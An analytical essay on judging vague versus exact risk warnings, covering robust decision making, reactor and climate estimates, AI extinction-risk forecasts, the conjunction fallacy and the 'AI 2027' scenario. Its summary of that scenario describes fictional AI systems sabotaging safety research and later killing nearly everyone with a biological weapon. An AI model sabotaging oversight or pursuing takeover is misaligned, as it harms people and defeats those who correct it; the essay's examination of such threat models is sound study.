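Requiring exact predictions also trades one kind of mistake for another, although defenders of the requirement seldom present it that way. Hardly anyone could meet the requirement, so it prevents nearly all false alarms, but it doesn't limit missed warnings. This might be a good rule for technologies that can do little harm, such as belt buckles.

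### Planning without agreeing on the odds

The parties to a decision sometimes can't agree even on a range. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a method for this kind of deep uncertainty at RAND, an American research institute. (This Popper is Steven, not Karl.) Instead of asking what the future will bring, they ask which actions today would turn out reasonably well across a wide range of futures. They call the method robust decision making, and Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it in four steps:

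1. The people involved agree on their goals, the actions they could take, and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts take a proposed plan and run a computer model of it hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which the plan fails.
4. They look at changes that would protect the plan against those conditions, and the people involved decide whether the protection is worth its cost. If not, they revise the plan and start again.

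One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for that future would have. In the table of the dam owner's costs, if he does nothing, his regret is zero when the chance of failure is low and $40 million when it is high. If he takes the precaution, his regret is $7.5 million when the chance is low and zero when it is high. Even if he has no idea which is more likely, he may prefer the precaution because the most he could regret is $7.5 million rather than $40 million.

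In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, made a 25-year plan that did not account for climate change. RAND later tested the plan against 200 combinations of assumptions. It failed in 120 of them, meaning it cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency had expected. The high costs came from a combination of much less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency had assumed. If the agency checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and adjusted the plan when the gap grew too large, failures fell to about 30. The agency chose to do this and also to recycle and store more water, which reduced failures to 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan.

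The 200 cases were a sample of assumptions, and nobody had said how likely each one was, so this does not mean that the original plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing. The people reporting this success also invented the method.

Their other example shows how a single prediction can hide the assumption that matters most. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, before Congress voted to renew the scheme, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the scheme Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption along with sixteen others, and found that the scheme would save taxpayers money if, without it, Congress paid almost any share of those owners' losses above zero.

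Somebody still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and that requires judgements of likelihood. A company's plan will look robust if it leaves out every disaster, and if a campaigner adds an absurd one, everybody may pay to guard against it. Lempert and colleagues made these judgements easier to see when they tried the method on sustainable development. They asked a group of experts to invent surprises that would break with current trends, tested the plan against them, and then described the bet people would be making if they ignored the few futures in which the plan still failed.

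### Two inexact findings that proved useful

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney to assess how far carbon dioxide would warm the earth. The panel put climate sensitivity, the eventual surface warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The main evidence came from two groups of modellers, whose results were around 2°C and 4°C. One of the modellers, Syukuro Manabe, later recalled that Charney set the range by subtracting half a degree from the lower figure and adding half a degree to the higher one.

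The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990 and again in 2013. Its latest full assessment, in 2021, narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. When governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the top of the official range was still three times the bottom. That range was enough to show that emissions were worth cutting, because even 1.5°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide would add up to a lot of warming if people kept burning more coal and oil.

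Charney's range was much less helpful for deciding how far to cut emissions. If carbon dioxide were the only influence on the climate, keeping the eventual warming to 2°C would allow a concentration of about 700 parts per million at the low end of the range, but only about 380 at the high end. The concentration passed 380 in the mid-2000s. Governments deciding how quickly to close their power stations had good reason to want a more precise estimate.

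The numbers in the 1975 reactor safety study were less reliable than the reasoning behind them. The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led the study for the US government and used event trees like the dam engineer's to estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and routine breakdowns, often made worse by human error, contributed more to the danger.

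In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities, and that it was impossible to tell whether those probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, some pumps stopped and a relief valve opened and stuck, letting cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

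Rasmussen's team had identified the kind of accident that regulators were neglecting, although they had studied two other plants and had not predicted a date or this exact sequence of events. Using the study's figures, the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island concluded that Americans should have expected such an accident in the roughly 400 reactor-years their plants had already run. Lewis's group was right to criticise the study's probabilities, but a regulator could have trained operators to deal with small leaks without trusting any of those probabilities.

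### When the numbers may be invented

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are much worse than Rasmussen's figures. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster needs some way to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents involving similar drivers. An astronomer estimating asteroid risk can count small impacts, extrapolate to large ones, and use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. There are no earlier extinctions caused by AI to study, and no reliable theory of how one would happen, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement.

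These judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. AI as Normal Technology says the participants' written reasons were mostly the sort of speculation that anyone might offer.

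Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't use a good track record to decide whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Using Brier scores, they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart confidently. But they give the forecasters different questions and mix the rare events with all the ordinary ones, which makes the problem look much harder than it is. Someone could instead look only at the occasions when the second forecaster said 1 per cent. If she said it about 300 unrelated disasters and none of them happened, she would probably be too pessimistic, because such a run would have only about a 5 per cent chance if she were right.

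They are on firmer ground when they say that skill at forecasting floods or bank failures may not carry over to superintelligent machines.

They list several reasons to think the estimates are too high. For example, people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. These suspicions are reasonable, but the same forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. That makes it harder to assume that they exaggerate everything about AI, though it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone.

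Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think a government needs a justification that reasonable people can accept before limiting anyone's freedom. This is the kind of judgement Rudner described, since it treats a needless restriction as worse than a needless expense. It's a respectable judgement, but someone who thinks failing to prevent extinction would be the worse mistake can reasonably disagree.

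They also think that restrictions would probably increase the danger. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer 2025 paper for the Knight Institute, argues that if only a few companies had powerful AI, a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it, and few outside researchers could look for flaws. They therefore dispute e as well as p in the action threshold. If a precaution makes the harm more likely, e is negative, and no probability of disaster is high enough to justify it.

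In a comment on the 2024 essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, Aryeh Englander asked how the authors could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can forecast it. He also pointed out that a policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible. He is right on both points, and the authors partly accept the second in the 2025 paper. They admit that some policies they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they tell governments to be ready to change course.

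The Knight Institute's May 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for strengthening society's defences instead of restricting what companies can release. The education researcher Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the paper, quotes its objection that extraordinary interventions restrict people because of "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". The paper applies this objection to extraordinary measures. As a general rule it would be far too strong, since it would stop a regulator from ordering repairs to a dam until the dam had failed. The paper's own proposals for early warning systems, research on risks and protection for whistleblowers only make sense if people discuss harms that haven't happened yet.

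A precaution that reduces the risk and has only minor downsides may be worth taking even on the lowest estimate, in which case it doesn't matter whose estimate is right. Most of the disagreement about AI policy is therefore about measures with serious downsides. A ban on AI development might be worthwhile if the risk is 12 per cent but foolish if it is 0.25 per cent, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has the evidence to choose between those numbers.

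### Very small chances of very large losses

Rebecca Roache was right that the stakes matter as well as the odds, but large enough stakes can outweigh everything else. As L grows, the threshold C/(eL) falls towards zero. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and says he will otherwise use magic to kill a quadrillion people in another universe. If each life is worth $1 million, you should pay him unless you are sure that the chance he is telling the truth is below 1 in 100 billion billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a similar story Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a good reason to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor think that some people who worry about AI make this mistake by counting everyone who might ever live as part of the loss.

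One good reply is that we have no reason to think paying the stranger would help. He might be just as likely to kill everyone because you paid, so e might be zero or negative. This reply works against most invented threats, because someone who makes up a disaster has usually made up the remedy too. It doesn't apply to a threat that has a real mechanism and a slightly effective remedy.

Another reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But a factory might have a million valves, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an explosion this year. An owner who ignores each valve ignores a total risk of about one in a thousand. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every general solution has some very unattractive consequence. Either a tiny chance of a huge benefit can outweigh any guaranteed good, or people must sometimes refuse a vastly better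 prize to avoid a tiny increase in the risk of getting nothing, or they must have circular preferences.

Nobody has solved this problem, but few decisions about technology depend on it. The dam's chance of failing is about 1 in 670 a year, and people insure their houses against less likely events. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent is far higher than the chance that the stranger's threat is real. If that estimate is roughly right, the risk deserves serious attention even from someone who counts only the people alive today. Narayanan and Kapoor questioned whether it is roughly right, and making L larger does not answer their question.

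### When the analysis itself is wrong

A risk analyst can also make a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If X is the disaster and A means that the analyst's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Analysts usually report only the chance of disaster if their argument is sound, P(X | A). Suppose physicists calculate that a new particle collider has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the earth, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster given such a mistake is one in ten thousand, the total chance is about one in ten million. That is a hundred times higher than the figure they calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is wrong.

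Scientists do sometimes miscalculate a hazard. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll and expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to it. The fallout harmed people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The correction is much smaller when the original estimate isn't tiny. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the engineer's event tree is badly wrong, and the dam would then have a 1 per cent chance of failing this year, her estimate rises from 1 in 670 to about 1 in 520. The correction can also lower an estimate. Someone may have an argument that AI is 50 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe, but think the argument has only an even chance of being sound. If they would put the risk at 1 per cent without the argument, their estimate should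 be about 25 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this point against forecasters. They argue that no model can be used to estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who allows for that chance ends up guessing. This is true, but leaving it out is a worse guess because it amounts to assuming the chance is zero.

Analysts can also look for a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Physicists defending the safety of the Large Hadron Collider used theories to predict what its collisions would produce, but they also pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. If each argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. The true chance is probably higher, because physicists who learned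 the same theories may share some of the same mistakes.

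## Whether more detail makes a warning more reliable

Adding detail to a warning makes it easier to check but less likely to be true, so there is some merit both in the complaint that a warning is too vague and in the complaint that it is too specific. Critics often dismiss a risk estimate as empty if it doesn't describe how the disaster would happen. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes an AI investor who complained that "doomers" never explain in convincing detail how things will go bad. When a warning does include a detailed story, critics tend to call it science fiction and point out that events never unfold exactly as described.

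### The Poland experiment

The conjunction rule says that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding detail to a warning can't make it more probable. For example, "the dam will fail in April because of a leak" can't be more probable than "the dam will fail". This holds whether or not the added details are related to the original claim.

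People often judge A and B together to be more likely than A alone when B gives them a reason to expect A. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability of "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the USA and the Soviet ..." in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both "a Russian invasion of Poland" and the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. (These are geometric means, which stop a few high answers from dominating.) The forecasters thus rated the longer story more than three times as likely, although it could come true only if the shorter one did.

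Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland than to judge how likely it is that both events will happen. The first probability is higher, and it raises people's estimate of the second. Nordmann accused ethicists of much the same mistake, dropping the "if" from their predictions.

But no forecaster in Istanbul answered both questions, so none contradicted himself. Perhaps the group that read the question without the added detail hadn't thought of Poland, although its government had imposed martial law seven months earlier. In that case their estimates were too low, and the detail helped the other group by reminding them of Poland. The experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible,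 but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

Their other experiments show that many people make the mistake even when they see both statements side by side. Of 115 students told about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58 per cent thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that such "biases are not biases". Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that people also make large errors when they estimate frequencies, where the right answer is less disputable. In their earlier work, for example, 65 per cent of students gave a higher estimate for the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for the percentage who had had a heart attack.

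Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the result to futurists in *Burdensome Details*. He worried that they could produce very plausible histories of the future, and that readers would accept many unsupported claims because a few central ones sounded strong. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any long story about AI, including those that end badly.

### Long stories and multiple routes

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole story comes true is

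0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11 per cent. Every step sounds likely, so a listener can easily agree with each of them and come away believing a story that is probably false.

Now suppose that a harm can come about by any of twenty separate routes, each with a 5 per cent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to the harm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. Each route on its own will probably come to nothing, but the harm is more likely than not. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios will tend to overrate the first kind of outcome and underrate the second. A careful plan can fail in many ways, all unlikely, and it is hard to tell a gripping story about all of them at once.

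A critic who proves that one of the twenty routes is impossible reduces the danger from 64 per cent to 62. He would have to rule out seven to bring it below half. So a flaw in one account of how a hazard could arise doesn't show that the hazard is imaginary. But a person can use this defence only if she has other routes in mind. She can't offer one route and, when it is disproved, just say that there must be nineteen more.

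The two sums also depend heavily on the steps or routes being independent, and often they are not. If we know only that each of the ten steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten happen could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent. It would be 80 per cent if a single cause, such as a flood of investment, would bring about all ten steps and none could happen without it. Similarly, if a harm has twenty routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of opening, its chance could be as low as 5 per cent, if they all open together, or as high as 100 per cent, if exactly one of them always opens.

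People can judge a long story more accurately by estimating the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If the first of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance and each later step then has a 95 per cent chance, the whole sequence has about a 50 per cent chance. When a harm could happen by many routes, it helps to look for something the routes share. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe in twenty ways may be assuming in all twenty that people have lost control of a very capable machine. A sceptic can then dispute that assumption without having to address each route separately.

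Both calculations are easy to abuse. Someone can make a danger look small by splitting the story into thirty steps and giving each a seemingly generous probability of 80 per cent, or make it look large by continuing to add routes to it.

### Three persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen thinks it is reasonable to ask for a detailed argument, but he gives three reasons why it is hard to make one about a machine much smarter than people. He calls these reasons "persuasion paradoxes".

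People today can't describe a route to disaster that only a superhuman mind could find. Novelists have a similar problem when they write characters cleverer than themselves, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen adds that the wall isn't completely opaque, since even a superintelligent machine could not break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Describing a route that people can find is still informative, because a cleverer machine could presumably find it too, so the route gives a minimum for what the machine could do. Yudkowsky's weaker chess player can likewise see some of Kasparov's good moves.

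A sufficiently strong argument for a danger will probably lead people to avert it. Nielsen imagines that somebody had published a convincing argument around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. Governments would have been much less likely to build them, and nobody would have seen the argument confirmed.

The most convincing evidence of a risk may be dangerous to publish. Instructions for building a cheap antimatter bomb at home would prove that such bombs are a threat, but would also create the threat. Nielsen compares this to being asked by your boss to make the case for firing you. He gives a real example in a later essay, *ASI existential risk* (2025). Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to build one but wouldn't explain it because it was too simple. According to Nielsen, at least two people responded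 to McPhee's book by working out plausible designs for home-made bombs, and apparently all they needed from Taylor was the knowledge that a simple method existed.

### The year-2000 problem

The year-2000 computer problem is the most familiar example of a self-defeating prediction, one that doesn't come true because people act on it. To save memory, many programmers had stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 their programs might treat the new year as 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing the faulty programs, which the US Department of Commerce estimated cost about $100 billion in the United States. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people decided that the danger had been imaginary. Nielsen mentions it as one of the earlier panics people think of when they dismiss the risk from AI.

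The quiet New Year can't settle the matter, because little would have gone wrong whether the repairs worked or there had never been much to repair. The sceptics' best evidence is that countries such as Italy, which had spent far less, also had few failures. This suggests that some of the money was wasted, but it doesn't show that all of it was, since those countries also used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

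Programmers had a better test, which was to run a copy of a program with the clock set forward. In 1997 they could safely check a conditional prediction such as "This program will go wrong in 2000 if nobody repairs it." Some faults still got through. A computer at a hospital in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 of them received the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

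Someone who says her warning prevented a disaster should be able to offer evidence of this kind, because otherwise anyone could take credit for averting a disaster that was never going to happen.

### Can these paradoxes excuse anything?

Someone warning about superintelligence could misuse Nielsen's paradoxes to explain away any objection. She could say that she gives no details because she is being responsible, that if her details turn out to be wrong, a superintelligent machine would have thought of something better, and that if nothing happens, her warning worked. Popper met the same kind of reasoning in his conversation with Adler. A clever explanation for the lack of evidence doesn't make a claim more credible if no evidence could count against it. Nielsen doesn't use the paradoxes this way. He says that they obstruct good arguments both for and against the risk, and that the current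 arguments on both sides aren't very good.

People can usually publish enough detail for others to check a warning without explaining how to cause the harm. For example, some biologists were working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the ordinary ones. Many of them later warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked, and announced that they were giving up the work. Other scientists can examine the claim about immune systems without learning how to build the bacteria.

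People can also name early signs and make intermediate predictions. Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* reports that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on AI tests in 2025 than people who expected it later. The scores are therefore some evidence about who is right, but weaker evidence than they look. A person may expect AI systems to do very well on tests and still think human-level machines are far off, if he thinks the tests measure little that matters. Epoch AI says this is a crucial difference between the forecaster Eli Lifland and Mechanize, the company run by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu. Lifland and Mechanize, like Simon and Ehrlich, would have to agree on what a result meant before a bet on it could settle much.

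Better tests may also take time to develop. Nielsen recalls that early in the twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether people could warm the climate, because they trusted different toy models. Scientists only began to develop satisfactory models in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks the debate about superintelligence is still at the toy-model stage.

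### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years with far more detail than most warnings contain. They explained that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this meant depicting one of many possible futures (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

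"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, with help from its AI systems, the company improves AI software 1.5 times as fast as its human researchers could alone. In early 2027 China steals its leading model. Over the rest of that year the systems take over the company's coding and then its research, and become much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Researchers notice signs that the systems are sabotaging work on AI safety, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing China, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other it slows down for a few months, and the American systems turn out to do what people want.

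Eli Lifland and his co-authors didn't think the whole story in *AI 2027* was likely. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says they had to trade detail against plausibility. To finish the story, they had to decide what the machines would want, and he recalls giving their choice perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. He thought the particular weapon mattered less, because once people have handed everything over to machines with other aims, the harm could come about in many ways and is "overdetermined".

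He also explains why a forecaster shouldn't simply write down the most likely event for each month. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each month of something very strange. In any given month, most likely nothing strange will happen, so a story built this way will contain no surprises. Yet the chance of at least one over five years is about 84 per cent, so the most probable single history can give a misleading picture of what to expect.

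Writing out the details also exposed a difficulty. Lifland and his coauthors tried for a while to write a good ending in which it took longer than a few months to make the machines safe. He says they couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because such an ending needed so much cooperation between countries. Someone who only says "we would slow down" may never discover this difficulty. Other people may have better ideas about how countries could cooperate.

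The detail made the story more persuasive, as the authors intended. Lifland says that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument, and that Scott Alexander, another co-author, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Given Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, this should worry anyone who finds the story convincing. The detail also gave critics more to attack. Gary Marcus called the story a work of fiction, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian news report based on one in the Guardian. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted in the same report, objected more usefully that society has enormous inertia and that AI systems would need many more practical skills to cope with the real world.

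Some readers remembered a simpler forecast than the authors had made. In January 2026, after Kokotajlo had moved his dates back, tportal wrote in a headline that he had warned of the end of the world by 2027. In the story, the machines kill people in 2030, and only in one ending. Although the title gives 2027, that was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and they thought a later date more likely than not.

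One critic responded well, by making his own predictions. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, he forecasts that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. He admits he was looking forward to gloating at Christmas and realised it wouldn't count unless he had published his forecast first.

### How the authors graded it

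Kokotajlo had written an earlier detailed scenario in 2021, describing what he expected AI to be like over the next five years. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right. The exceptions included a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't happen, and American limits on chip exports to China, which he predicted for 2024 but which came in 2022. Alexander is sympathetic to Kokotajlo, but anyone can check his assessment against the original post.

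AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) contains the group's own marks for the first part of the newer scenario. These are some of the predictions:

| Prediction | Result, according to the authors |
|---|---|
| An AI system scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
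| AI companies are worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much as of October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |

The authors concluded in February 2026 that the progress they could measure had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of their other predictions were on pace. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) agrees that they were right about AI agents, which struggled with consumers but made enormous progress in research and coding.

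The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, which gave it a lot of freedom over the result. Averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, but it averaged the categories instead, which gave a lower score, because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power and it didn't want those to dominate. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete was either 66 or 104 per cent of the expected pace, depending on which curve the project counted, because its original graph contained an error. It had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025. In reply to a reader, it explained that it had published before the results of a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

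Another reader asked how the forecasters could grade a lead of 0 to 2 months without saying which company was ahead, and pointed out that they had never defined "frequently" in their prediction that companies would frequently update their models. Even a forecast this detailed left room for argument. Still, readers could find these faults only because the forecasters had published their predictions and grades.

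The forecast changed in November 2026, after METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. If METR is right, Lifland and colleagues calculate, this acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by then. They now expect machines that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

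There are good reasons to be careful with this revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the authors have gone somewhat too far. He thinks the chance of such machines in 2027 is a little under half, and that a plan is bad if it works only if they arrive then, or only if they don't. But the authors' expectation of fast progress looks less eccentric now than it did to many critics in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and most AI experts had expected too little.

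All these results concern the speed of AI progress. They provide very little evidence about whether the machines will have goals that people don't share, or whether they will kill anyone, so a reader could accept the story's dates and reject its ending. The story also includes an earlier sign of this danger, since researchers catch the machines apparently sabotaging safety work well before the takeover. People can look for such sabotage in real systems now, even if they disagree about what will happen in 2030.

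## How early warnings turned out

It is too early to judge the ending of "AI 2027", but people can compare older warnings with what happened. A useful comparison includes what anyone could state exactly at the time, what the people giving the warning said, how things turned out, and what a demand for exact predictions would have stopped them from saying.

### The atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that the idea of getting power from atoms was "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists split atoms by firing charged particles at them, most of the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

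Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a method that Rutherford hadn't considered. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, and the number would keep doubling. After eighty doublings it would be

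2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, eighty doublings take less than a millionth of a second.

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work, or whether any would. He hoped beryllium would, and later indium, but neither did. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep his patent secret. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the first clear evidence that neutrons split uranium.

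For five years, Szilard had a sound conditional prediction but did not know whether anyone could meet the condition. A government would have been right to refuse him a factory. But he mainly wanted secrecy and some time in a laboratory, which were small requests, and under the strict standard he could not even have explained why he wanted them.

By August 1939, when Albert Einstein signed the letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to draft, the two men could identify uranium as the element and a chain reaction as the mechanism. In the text reproduced in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, they call a chain reaction "almost certain" in the immediate future, but a powerful bomb only "conceivable—though much less certain". They thought that one bomb, brought in by boat, might destroy a whole port, and that such bombs might well be too heavy for an aircraft.

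Six years after Einstein and Szilard warned of atomic bombs, an American aircraft dropped one weighing about four tonnes on Hiroshima. They had been thinking of a large mass of ordinary uranium, but the bomb used mostly uranium-235, a rare form. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, saw how much difference using uranium-235 would make, and calculated that about 600 grams might be enough. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, some eighty times their estimate. Yet they were right that a bomb would fit in an aircraft, which was what the British government needed to know.

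Even the people who built the bomb couldn't have met the exact-prediction standard. Before the first test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the explosion, and their guesses ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was about 20,000 tons. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, had said that the bomb would never go off, and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. Nielsen defends him, noting that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and that the bomb would seem impossible to anyone who had never heard of nuclear weapons. Like Rutherford, Leahy knew a great deal about the existing methods, which made him too confident that there were no others.

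Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter to Roosevelt was right about the physics, but Germany never came close to building the bomb they feared. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known this. The letter also helped to start the programme that produced the weapon. This history gives more support to the worry that talking about a hazard may bring it about than to the complaint that the letter was inexact.

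### The ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, Molina and Rowland argued, nothing would remove the gases from the lower atmosphere. They would drift upwards until ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine, which destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

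Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it.

The two chemists could therefore state the mechanism exactly, but nobody could say how much ozone the world would lose. The US National Academy of Sciences kept estimating the eventual loss if companies went on releasing CFCs at about the current rate, and its answer kept changing as chemists remeasured the reactions:

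| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

Anyone waiting for a reliable estimate of ozone loss would have been least worried in 1984. The next year, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay now fell every October to roughly 60 per cent of its 1960s level. No model had predicted this, because the models covered only reactions between gases. Researchers later found that chlorine was becoming active on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the extreme cold above Antarctica.

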